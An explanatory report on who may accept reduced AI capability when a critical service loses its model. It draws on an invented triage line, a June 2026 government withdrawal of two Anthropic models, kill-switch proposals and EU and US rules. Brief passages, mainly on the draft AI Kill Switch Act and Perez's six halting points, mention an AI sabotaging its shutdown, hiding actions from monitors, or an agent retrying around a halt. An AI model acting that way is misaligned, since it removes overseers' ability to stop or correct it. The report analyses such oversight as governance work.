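# Who holds authority to accept reduced AI capability during an emergency

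## What has to be decided when a service loses its usual AI?

Hospitals, banks and emergency lines now rely on AI models for work that people used to do, such as sorting patients, approving payments and watching for fraud. Those models sometimes fail or grow less accurate, and sometimes a supplier or a government withdraws them. The service must then close or run in a reduced mode, meaning any planned way of working below its normal capability. Acceptance authority is the recognized right to decide that a service will run at reduced capability and to accept the added risk on the organization's behalf. Two organizations are usually involved: the provider, which develops or supplies the AI, and the deployer, which uses it to run a service.

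### An advice line with four ways of working

As an invented example, a regional health advice line takes calls from people who feel ill and do not know whether they need an ambulance, a doctor or rest. An AI model talks to each caller, reads the caller's medical record and sorts the calls by urgency, which health services call triage. The advice line is the model's deployer, and the outside company it buys the model from is the provider.

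The nearest real service to the invented line is England's NHS 111. NHS England (2026) counted 19.9 million calls to it in 2025/26, about 54,500 a day, with an average wait of 54 seconds for an answer. Researchers at the University of Oxford describe its triage as a deterministic algorithm, meaning a fixed and largely linear series of questions. Clinicians or clinical advisers assess 45% of the triaged calls. On the invented line, a model sorts the calls instead.

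When nothing is wrong, the line runs on its usual model, which answers at once however many people ring and writes a full record of every call. The model also makes mistakes, and the line's managers accepted a certain rate of them at launch.

The weaker model is an older, smaller one that the line keeps on its own servers. Callers barely notice the change, because speed, volume and record-keeping stay much the same. Accuracy falls, though more in some cases than others. The model may fail to put a heart attack that feels like indigestion at the top of the list, even though it still does so for a textbook one.

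Nurses can also take the calls themselves, an arrangement called a human queue. A nurse may well judge a single call better than either model. But there are only so many nurses, so the line handles fewer calls, more slowly, and nurses write shorter notes as the queue grows. The danger shifts to callers who haven't reached a nurse, including those who hang up.

When the computers go down altogether, call handlers read questions off a printed card and follow the arrows. The cards are designed to err towards caution, so ambulances are sent to people who do not need them. Handlers using cards cannot see previous calls, such as two from the same caller the day before. Someone also has to type up the paper records afterwards, and some may be missing.

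The weaker model can handle more calls than the nurses but may be less accurate. Which of the two is safer depends on how many people are calling and how many nurses are on shift, so these modes cannot be neatly ranked from better to worse.

### Six decisions inside one switch

Staff would probably call all this "switching to the fallback", but it involves at least six decisions. The fallback is the specific model, staff or procedure that takes over.

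Somebody has to detect the failure. An outage is easy to spot, but silent degradation, in which a system loses accuracy while still responding on time, is much harder. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) ranks it as the most important of AI's distinctive failures and gives the example of a credit-scoring model whose applicants gradually change. The model's decisions get steadily worse, but it still scores every application on time and every availability monitor stays green. Catching this takes checks on the inputs and on the correctness of the outputs, and somebody must decide in advance what level of error counts as a failure of the service. On the advice line, a clinician therefore has to help define the alarm that an engineer will monitor.

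Declaring an emergency is a separate decision from accepting reduced AI capability. It brings in extra staff and often changes who is in charge, and a duty manager can do it before anyone knows what is wrong with the model.

Choosing a mode depends on facts that change by the hour, such as how many nurses came in today, whether the weaker model still works, and where the cards are. Software can make this choice. A Microsoft design guide describes AI systems that automatically fall back to an earlier technology, a simpler model or a person when uncertainty reaches a set threshold. It also lists ways this can go wrong, including a hand-off that comes too late or is too faint for the person to notice. Even when the fallback is automatic, someone made the decision months earlier when they picked the threshold, perhaps without thinking of it as a clinical matter.

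Accepting the added risk means stating, on the organization's behalf, that some extra missed heart attacks or longer waits are tolerable for now. American federal agencies have a similar role, the authorizing official, which the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines as a senior official who can "formally assume responsibility for operating a system at an acceptable level of risk". That definition concerns permission to run an information system and doesn't mention emergencies or AI, but the same idea applies here, that one identifiable person takes on the risk in the organization's name.

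Every reduced mode also makes some people wait or gives them a worse service, and someone has to decide which people. Taking chest pain before rashes is an easy decision, and a senior nurse can make it. It is harder to decide whether the advice line should stop handling minor illness and send those callers to pharmacists, or whether callers who speak little English should skip the weaker model and go straight to a nurse. Closing part of a public service, such as advice on minor illness, may need the consent of its funder.

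Someone must also decide when to return the line to normal. A model that is running again may still make errors, and the people who most want it back, because their nurses are exhausted, may not be the best judges of whether it is ready. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none that specifies who may authorize a return to service.

In a single emergency, an engineer might detect the fault, a duty manager declare the emergency and choose an operating mode, a medical director accept the risk, a senior nurse rank the callers, and an executive end the emergency. In a small service, one person might do all six tasks.

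Some of this is also decided long before the emergency. Shelby sorts AI dependencies by what remains without them. A substitutable dependency has another model or provider available, a degradable one can revert to people or fixed rules, and an irreducible one has no viable fallback. In one of Shelby's illustrations, which are stylized and not drawn from real firms, an AI assistant answers customers while a staffed contact centre stands ready to take over. The danger is that the organization will be tempted to shrink the contact centre. Once an organization has let its manual process decline too far, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional", even if it is still listed in the risk register. A finance director who cuts the advice line's nursing budget in April leaves whoever is on duty in January with one fewer option.

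### Authority, ability, responsibility and accountability

People tend to confuse authority, technical ability, responsibility and accountability. Authority is the recognized right to make a decision that others will act on. Technical ability is the means to carry it out, including the login, skill, staff and time. Responsibility is a duty, assigned beforehand, to see that something gets done. Accountability is the obligation to answer for the result afterwards, whether to a board, a regulator or a patient's family.

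When a service loses its usual AI, the ability to switch to a weaker model, the authority to accept the added risk and the accountability for the outcome may belong to different people. On a medical advice line's night shift, an engineer can route every call to the weaker model with one command, and is responsible for keeping the line running. But nobody has authorized the engineer to accept more missed strokes in order to keep answering calls. The medical director has that authority but is asleep and has no login. The chief executive must answer to the regulator but won't hear about the decision until morning. If the engineer switches, callers face a risk that nobody with the authority to accept it has accepted, but if the engineer waits, their calls may go unanswered.

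In English health care, clinical safety officers might fill the gap. They are clinicians who oversee the risks of digital tools under two standards, one for manufacturers of health software and one for the care organizations that use it, which is roughly the distinction between provider and deployer. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies must at present "have regard to" these standards, a weaker duty than compliance, and that every focus group in the review found critical gaps in them, including in AI governance. BMJ Group reported in August 2026 that the NHS organizations in one survey had on average one full-time officer each, which is not enough to cover nights and weekends. Whether an officer's responsibility for overseeing risk includes the authority to accept a weaker model overnight depends on what each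 organization has written down.

The same split appears outside health care. Adobe's head of AI and data governance, writing in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance*, argues that ethics officers and AI councils can generally flag a problem but cannot stop a model, because people whose main job is shipping products hold that power. This is one insider's opinion, but data from Perez point in a similar direction. Perez had two language models code 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms, and in about 80% of them nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technical ability in 126. Those proportions need some care, because a coding rule automatically assigned deepfakes and similar content to missing authority. For physical harms, ability was missing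 more often (51 cases) than authority (13). The figures support the view that authority and ability can be missing separately, but they don't measure how often either is missing in a hospital.

When a service buys AI from an outside provider, it stays accountable for the results but has even less control over the AI. Perez lists six places where someone could halt a running AI agent, from the model down to the power supply, and the provider typically controls both the model and the servers it runs on. The advice line can cut its own connection to the model, but it cannot repair the model or keep it running once the provider retires it. *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* (Duffus and May, 2026) describes the same problem in banking, where the vendor often has the power to spot a fault, take the system offline and report the fault, while the bank answers to the regulators. A named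 owner inside the bank has no real authority over the system unless the contract grants it.

### Stopping an AI and doing without one

When the advice line loses its model, the harm comes from the AI's absence, and nurses and shift managers have more of the useful knowledge than security engineers do. Much of the public discussion of emergency power over AI instead concerns kill switches, which shut down an AI that has become dangerous. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), for example, describes companies experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop rogue agents and shut down the computing resources they need.

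These problems combine when a deployer has to switch off its own AI because it has gone wrong. Duffus and May argue that a kill switch has no practical use if managers will not disable a failing system because critical work would stop with it. Their employer, the compliance company Wolters Kluwer, surveyed 230 US banking professionals, and about 72% named either kill-switch protocols or reporting AI failures to regulators as the area where they felt least prepared. The company sells products for such problems, so its figure warrants some caution. But the reasoning holds without it, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risk, makes much the same argument that an organization can keep its legal authority and physical access and still find intervention increasingly difficult because it has no workable alternative. For example, a medical director may have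 the authority to order the model off but be largely unable to use that authority without nurses to take the calls.

Perez and Shelby disagree on whether anyone must keep such an alternative. Perez finds no legal duty on hospitals, banks or utilities to sustain essential services through an AI interruption. But the continuity rules Perez cites for this are American, and Shelby reads the UK's financial rules as already requiring firms to keep disruption to important services within set limits, including disruption from AI failures.

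### When nobody decides

Early one morning in February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. Every rider had the authority and ability to press the button, but none had the job of doing so.

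On the advice line, inaction would look more respectable. Suppose the nurses suspect that the usual model has begun to rate chest pain as less urgent than it is. They tell the engineer, whose monitors show no fault. The engineer emails the provider, and the duty manager hears that the provider is looking into it. Each has acted sensibly, but the model is still taking calls. The line is now running below its normal capability without a plan, and nobody has compared the loss of accuracy with the delays callers would face if they had to wait for a nurse. If a manager had deliberately chosen a model this inaccurate, the log would at least record who decided, when and why, whereas here the callers bear the added risk without anyone having accepted it.

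Waiting can still be right, because ten minutes spent checking the nurses' suspicion may be safer than putting every caller in a queue. But someone with the authority to accept ten more minutes of risk should make the decision to wait and set a time limit.

### Why the question has become pressing

The invented line is only slightly ahead of real ones. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care* announces an AI triage tool in the NHS App that should reach more than 200,000 patients within twelve months and be open to all app users by April 2028. In an initial trial at a practice in Sussex, the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29%. Patients will still be able to contact their practice in the traditional ways, which provides a partial fallback as long as practices don't cut their phone staff to match the shorter queue. A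 University of Oxford team has £709,630 to test AI triage that draws on patients' medical records in urgent care, which is very nearly what the invented line does.

BMJ Group reports that 70% of the 14,848 digital technologies in use across the NHS bodies that researchers surveyed lacked documented safety assurance. The count covers all kinds of software, most of it presumably simpler than a triage model.

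Finance adopted AI earlier. Shelby cites a survey by UK regulators which found that about three quarters of financial firms were already using AI in 2024, and that most of those uses involved some autonomous decision-making. The numbers are probably higher now. A deployer can also lose a model that works well. Perez recounts that in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two of its most capable models from everyone after a US government order.

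## Who can take the AI away, and what say do its users have?

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on June 9, 2026, three days before the order. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, particularly in cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations that defend computer systems.

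### The evening of June 12

The fullest account of the day is Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relies mostly on unnamed sources. On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, showed officials a report about a weakness in the safeguards. The next morning, officials tried for hours without success to persuade Anthropic to take Fable 5 down. At 1 pm, according to a source at the company, the government called to say both models had to be taken down within 90 minutes because of a national security threat it did not describe. The written order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

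Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the order under export-control law. It barred foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The order let Americans keep their access, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore cut off everyone's access to the two models and kept its others running. Americans lost access through the company's decision, though it could hardly have done otherwise that evening.

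Users who followed the news closely had about an hour's warning, and others had less or none. Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that night that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. At 9:01 pm Willison had read Anthropic's announcement and could still use the model, but at 9:59 pm the script failed.

The failed request returned an error message with the advice "Please use Opus 4.8", a less capable Anthropic model. Requests didn't switch over automatically, so any software that asked for Fable 5 by name stopped working until someone changed it, unless its developers had already built in a fallback. Anthropic couldn't know whether Opus 4.8 was good enough for each customer's use, so each deployer had to judge that alone, on a Friday night.

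It is unclear whether any critical service suffered. *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* (Willing, 2026) quotes a post by Alistair Carns, a British member of Parliament, saying that British hospitals had been piloting the model. Carns named no hospital, and no hospital, bank or emergency line appears to have reported an interruption, perhaps because few organizations would have put a three-day-old model in charge of anything important. The organizations using Mythos 5 for cyber defence had more to lose. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that the withdrawal set back the cyber capabilities of US allies, but gives no examples.

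### The dispute over the order

The government argued that Fable 5 was only as safe as its safeguards. David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House council of science advisers, said that if those safeguards failed, people would gain access to cyber capabilities they should not have, and that Anthropic was responsible for fixing any weakness. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access itself.

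Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other public models could already do what the report demonstrated. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop new releases across the industry. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in statute. The published evidence mostly supports Anthropic's view of how serious the weakness was, though much of it comes from Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom the company shared the report, also thought the government's response was disproportionate. The government has not published its own assessment.

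How officials reached the decision matters more to deployers than who was right about the weakness. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional hearing in July that the bureau had acted on the government's evaluation of the risks. He also testified that other government departments had not reviewed the order and that no such review was needed (S&P Global, 2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in the letter. One allows interim controls on new technologies essential to national security, and the other covers the risk that a product will reach a foreign military or intelligence service. Neither ground addresses what a hospital or bank loses when it can no longer use its model.

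The law firm also doubts the order's legal basis, because the Commerce Department had earlier advised that using software over the cloud was not an export. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, employs developers in Canada and was building Fable 5 into its products. It sued the government on June 23, claiming a "contractual right and license" to the model, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Customers can sue, but this outage ended after eighteen days, before a court could help.

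### Who got the models back first

Access returned in stages. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter that let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described them as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed off for everyone. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day on Anthropic's own services. Customers who reached it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to restore those connections.

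In the meantime, Anthropic had worked with the government on a stricter filter to address the reported weakness. On June 18, four members of Congress from both parties had asked Lutnick what criteria would apply to restoring access and who in the administration would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In practice, the Commerce Department decided after negotiating with Anthropic. Deployers had no formal part in the talks. The list suggests that officials gave some weight to critical services, though it took them two weeks.

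### Outages, rerouting and bans on a supplier

In an ordinary outage, nobody decides to take the model away. The provider usually wants it back as much as its customers do, so there is nothing to negotiate, but nobody can promise when it will return. An outage can also be harder to work around than the June 12 withdrawal, when Anthropic's other models kept running. A failure in a provider's servers or login system may take down both the usual model and the recommended substitute. A deployer whose only fallback comes from the same provider may then have to rely on staff working on paper.

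A provider can also take away part of a model and leave the rest. Fable 5 has automatic filters that check for dangerous requests and responses. When a filter blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. The company deliberately set the filters to catch some harmless requests too, and the stricter filter it trained in June catches more of them in routine programming work. Anthropic says it did this to offer the model's other abilities widely. That is reasonable for a general product, but the company made the choice for all its customers without knowing what each used the model for.

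Perez notes that Fable 5's filters also cover biology and chemistry. On the invented health advice line, a parent whose child has swallowed a cleaning product might use words that trip a filter meant for chemical weapons. The weaker model would answer that call, and the usual model would answer the next one. If the line's software did not pass on the provider's notification, its managers would be running a reduced mode for some callers without knowing it, and those callers might be the ones dealing with poisonings and infections. The managers would need to count how often this happens and test the weaker model on those calls.

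Finally, a government can tell its own agencies to stop using a supplier. In a separate dispute, the US government moved to put Anthropic on a supply-chain blacklist because the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access* reports that the two sides are fighting this in federal courts in Washington and California. Unlike the June order, a ban on a supplier leaves the model running for everyone else, so an agency could move its work to another model in stages if whoever orders the ban allows the time. But the people who depend on the model each day may have no more say than they would in an outage, because their superiors make the decision.

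### Six places to stop an AI agent

These cases involve different people because an AI service depends on several organizations. This is clearest with an AI agent, which combines a model with a program that lets it act, such as by sending messages or changing records. The table shows who controls each of Perez's six halting places and what a halt there may leave behind.

| Where the halt happens | Who usually controls it | What the halt may leave behind |
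|---|---|---|
| The model | Provider | The program may still carry out earlier instructions |
| The agent's connections to tools and services | Deployer | The program may retry or find another route |
| The server running the agent's program | Deployer or cloud company | Someone can start the program again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Provider | The program keeps running, with some actions under way |
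| The processors underneath | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls cover buying chips, not running them |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Records may be damaged, and past actions still stand |

The deployer controls at most two of these, and both affect only its own use. Any one of these organizations can interrupt the service, so the deployer needs all of them to keep cooperating if its agent is to keep running. On June 12 the government, which had no switch of its own, put legal pressure on the provider, which had one.

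Perez's last column also matters for a fallback, because halting the agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Suppose the advice line's agent can request ambulances, and someone cuts off the model during a busy hour. Some requests will have gone through, others may be waiting, and the nurses who take over may not know which are which. They could send a second ambulance to one caller and none to another. Whoever orders the switch therefore needs a list of unfinished actions as well as a substitute for the model.

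Perez also compares AI deployers with airlines. An airline employs engineers who understand its aircraft and can challenge the manufacturer. A hospital can't inspect its AI model in the same way. If nurses suspect that the model has become worse, the hospital can stop using it and report the problem, but it mostly has to rely on the provider to find out what happened.

### What a contract can secure

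A deployer's contract can make up for some of this lack of control. The simplest term to ask for is a promise that the provider will warn customers well before it changes or retires a model. This works for decisions the provider makes itself, but it would have helped less in June, since Anthropic could not give its customers more warning than it had. Even so, more than four and a half hours passed between the written order and the moment Willison lost access. A clause requiring the provider to phone a named person on duty as soon as such an order arrived could have given a hospital most of an evening to call in staff.

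Version pinning keeps a service on an exact version of a model, so that an update does not change the service's behaviour before the deployer has tested it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advice to companies from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, singles out software that automatically adopts the latest model. A service set up that way could have moved to Fable 5 on June 9 and lost it on June 12 without anyone at the deployer choosing either. A service pinned to Opus 4.8 would have continued as before.

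However, pinning does not keep a version available once the provider withdraws it, so a service pinned to Fable 5 would have received the error message. Pinning may also fail to keep the service's behaviour the same. Fable 5 returned on July 1 under its old name but with a stricter filter, and some harmless requests that it used to handle went to the weaker model instead. A careful contract would cover changes to filters and routing as well as to the model.

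Contracts also offer limited protection when a government steps in. Legion believed it had a contractual right to Fable 5, but accepted in its complaint that Anthropic had acted only because the government ordered it to. This is presumably why Legion sued the government and not its supplier. In an outage, contracts often give customers some money back, which may be enough for a shop but doesn't help a caller with chest pain.

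A second supplier offers better protection, but only if the deployer has prepared to switch. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check a substitute against their validation procedures, their promises to customers and any rules on their data before they send work to it. A hospital that starts those checks after losing its usual model is too late. The second supplier should also be able to remain available if the first is cut off. Perez notes that OpenAI delayed a model in the same month at the US government's request, so a European bank with two American suppliers would still depend on one government. The advice line is less exposed to this risk because it keeps its older model on its own servers.

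Some companies are asking their suppliers for the opposite protection, a way to stop an AI that misbehaves. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, points out that customers can no longer unplug systems that run on someone else's computers. The contract for a critical service needs both protections.

### A bill for ordering shutdowns

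The June order relied on a law written for exports, whereas the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a power to order shutdowns directly. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had also signed the June letter to Lutnick, introduced it with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, on July 23 as H.R. 9917. The bill is not law, but in late November Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before newly elected members take their seats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

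The U.S. House of Representatives draft dated July 13 would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary could order a company to stop running a model, cut off its users or shut it down. The orders could apply only to companies that offer very large AI systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

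The Secretary could use this power only after a serious incident. The draft's examples include an AI that sabotages its own shutdown, hides its actions from monitors, or behaves in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. A weakness in a model's safeguards that has not led to such an incident does not clearly qualify, so the bill might not have applied in June 2026. The draft also would not stop a government from using export controls again.

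For deployers, the most useful part of the draft concerns fallbacks. When writing rules on what AI companies must be able to do, the Secretary would have to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as gradual measures such as slowing a model down or moving operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. These requirements apply only to writing the rules, while an emergency order need only be proportionate to the incident. The draft also does not say who would judge whether an earlier version was safe enough for a particular service. A provider could move every hospital to last year's model within minutes without knowing which of them could work safely with it.

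A company that received an order would have to tell operators and users about it, as far as practicable, and explain how it might affect them. The draft sets no minimum notice period. Only the company could appeal. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

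A hospital that lost its model would have no appeal under the draft. Bhargava reads the bill as leaving ordinary deployers outside its scope, which spares them its costs but also gives them no standing to object. An appeal would probably come too late anyway, since even the quickest could take a week and emergency lines have to be answered immediately. Critical services would gain more from a list, agreed in advance, of who may keep a model for a few extra hours or days while they move to something else. The exemption of June 26 shows that officials can draw up such a list, but they did so only after the models were no longer available.

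## What do AI laws and standards say about who may suspend or replace an AI system?

The AI Kill Switch Act is still a bill, but the European Union already has a law that covers stopping AI systems. Its AI Act of 2024 sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI for sorting emergency calls, triaging emergency patients and scoring people's credit. If the invented advice line were in Dublin, its model would probably count as high-risk. Four provisions affect who may stop or replace such a system, two that bind the provider and two that bind the deployer.

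### Stopping a high-risk system in the EU

Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider to give the people overseeing the system a stop button, or something similar, that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state, and Perez points out that no public authority has the power to press the button. When a triage model halts in the middle of a call, the caller is safe only if one of the deployer's nurses picks up the phone.

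Article 15 requires providers to make high-risk systems robust, but it does not require them to keep a fallback. Providers "may" use backup plans. These would be backups for the AI system, such as a second server, and not for the service that depends on it.

Article 26(2) comes closest to acceptance authority. It requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Read together with Article 14, that authority must include the power to interrupt the system. It is much less clear that it includes choosing what replaces the system or accepting, on the organization's behalf, that some more heart attacks will be missed. The article also does not specify when overseers must be available. The advice line could name its medical director as overseer and still have nobody awake at 3 am with authority to act, although a regulator might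 then doubt that the director had the necessary support.

Under Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act, a deployer must suspend its use of a system if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. It must also tell the provider or distributor, and the national authority that supervises such products. The Act takes its definition of risk from EU product-safety law, which covers only dangers beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose, so ordinary errors do not trigger the duty to suspend. The article makes no exception for services where stopping would do more harm than continuing.

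Suppose two nurses are on shift, 300 people are calling, and the nurses suspect that the model is rating chest pain too low. A literal reading of the article may require the line to switch the model off, even if callers would be safer with a flawed model than in such a long queue. A lawyer could argue that a risk isn't unreasonable if the alternative is riskier, but the text is unclear on this.

The deployer must also judge for itself whether the risk exists. Perez objects that the deployer has little independent information for making this judgment, because the provider writes the instructions and the deployer cannot inspect the model.

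The Act covers replacing a system in less detail. A deployer that changes an AI system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of a provider. A hospital that lost its triage model and used a general-purpose chatbot instead could therefore become the chatbot's legal provider during an emergency that left no time to test it. A weaker model is a practical fallback only if someone has already assessed it for the same job.

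### The new timetable

None of these four duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include triage and credit scoring, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national supervisors were running late. The Parliament and the Council adopted it on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, so some accounts from earlier in the summer that describe the delay as provisional are out of date.

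If a system such as a triage model is already in service when the duties start, they apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private hospital could in principle run an unchanged model indefinitely without any of these duties, but providers update AI models so often that few may stay exempt for long.

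The European Union also told the European Commission to specify, by August 2027, where product laws that protect people at least as well may apply instead of Articles 14 and 15. This affects only AI in regulated products. Article 26 is not among the articles the Commission can limit, so a hospital using an AI medical device would keep its own duty to assign overseers and suspend use.

### American guidance and the rules for federal agencies

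NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (January 2023) recommends in item MANAGE 2.4 that organizations have working mechanisms to replace, disengage or deactivate AI systems that perform in ways inconsistent with their intended use, and that they assign responsibility for doing so. The framework is voluntary, and each organization chooses who gets the responsibility. Because the item covers only systems that perform badly, it does not address the case where a deployer loses a sound model because the provider withdraws it.

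Federal agencies must follow AI rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the President's executive office. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. These practices would cover a triage model at a veterans' hospital but not at a private one. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the rules to a Biden-era memo and a decade of advocacy before it, so the basic approach has survived a change of administration.

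An identifiable official must sign to accept the risk of each high-impact use, after an independent reviewer inside the agency has examined it. OMB wants agencies to place this power at "the lowest appropriate level", preferably with someone accountable for the results of the work. This is more specific than anything in the EU Act. The assessment must also consider the effects of not using the AI, but nobody has to sign to accept the risk of running without it. The process is separate from the authorization of information systems, so one official may have accepted the risks of the computer system and another the risks of the AI running on it.

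Agencies had until April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place, and must safely discontinue any high-impact system that does not meet them. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must justify the waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year. The waiver lets the officer weigh the harm of stopping a system, which Article 26(5) does not clearly allow. But the officer may not delegate this power to other officials, and the memo sets out no emergency procedure, so a veterans' hospital that wanted a waiver on a Saturday night would have to reach the officer personally.

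Moving to a weaker model could also count as a "significant modification", which calls for a new assessment. An agency would benefit from assessing the fallback model at the same time as the usual one.

### Seven binding rules among forty instruments

Of the forty AI laws, standards and company policies in Perez's survey, only seven contain binding stopping requirements: the EU AI Act, a California law, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws and a Vietnamese law. Some of these requirements have little to do with emergencies. California's law, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labels marking content as AI-generated.

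Only the EU Act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system in operation. The Korean law lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Whoever receives the request must comply unless they have good cause to refuse. A hospital that could not treat its patients without the AI might plausibly claim good cause. In Vietnam, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system when a serious incident occurs, and government agencies can order a suspension.

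None of the seven requires anyone to weigh what a critical service would lose if its AI system were suspended or replaced. Perez found that concern only in two American proposals, H.R. 9917 and California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

The count depends on what Perez chose to include. Perez left out laws, such as vehicle codes, that govern existing activities in which people now use AI. That is reasonable in a survey of AI law, but it excludes most rules on hospitals and banks, which are the most likely to include a duty to keep services running. The survey also omits the OMB memo, which orders agencies to discontinue certain systems and so could arguably count as an eighth binding requirement.

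Including it would not change Perez's finding that no instrument specifies who may authorize a return to service. OMB lets an agency resume using a system once it complies, but does not name the official who decides whether it complies.

### How often people stop harmful AI

Perez studied what happens in practice using the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held 1,480 reported harms and near misses in May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding rules, and two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded the other 1,400. Excluding the 187 cases in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213. The models recorded what, if anything, had stopped each system and whether a stop would have been feasible.

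Roughly 80% of the incidents, 972 in all, had no stop. Only 32 of the 241 stops came from an automatic cut-off inside the system. The rest came from companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers, so someone usually had to decide to stop the system.

By Perez's count, someone could have stopped the system in 340 of the 972 incidents where no one did. These cases are the closest to that of a manager who has the authority to act but hesitates. The count is uncertain because the two models disagreed in 273 of the 972 incidents about whether a stop had been available or would first have needed new technology or legal authority. Perez counted the stop as available when no other rule settled the matter.

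The database limits what the study can show because it includes only reported harms, and deepfakes attract more reports than a quiet error in a bank. A hospital that noticed a failing model and moved its patients to nurses in time would probably never appear. The coding rules also don't count a withdrawal as a stop if it comes after the harm is complete. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of use within days, but the case is coded as having no stop. More fundamentally, the database covers harm that AI causes and contains little about harm from losing an AI that worked.

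Using language models as coders made it possible to read every case, but the results are more reliable for some questions than others. Before Perez resolved their differences, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of cases, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Agreement on feasibility was weak, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen because they were hard, and changed the coding of five.

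The headline figure is more reliable than the detailed results. About 83% of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically had no stop. The figure describes this database fairly well, but it is a poor guide to how often a hospital or bank would fail to act.

### Must essential services be able to work without AI?

Perez claims that continuity law does not require essential services to be able to run without AI, and supports this with three American examples. The hospital example is the security rule under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law. That rule requires an emergency plan, but its purpose is to protect electronic patient data, so it supports the claim but is a weak test of it. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, provides a better test. In 2016 it began requiring hospitals to plan for continuity of operations in all kinds of emergencies, and those plans must include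 delegations of authority. A hospital would struggle to argue that its plan could ignore the loss of its triage AI, but the requirement sets no minimum level of care that staff must be able to give without AI.

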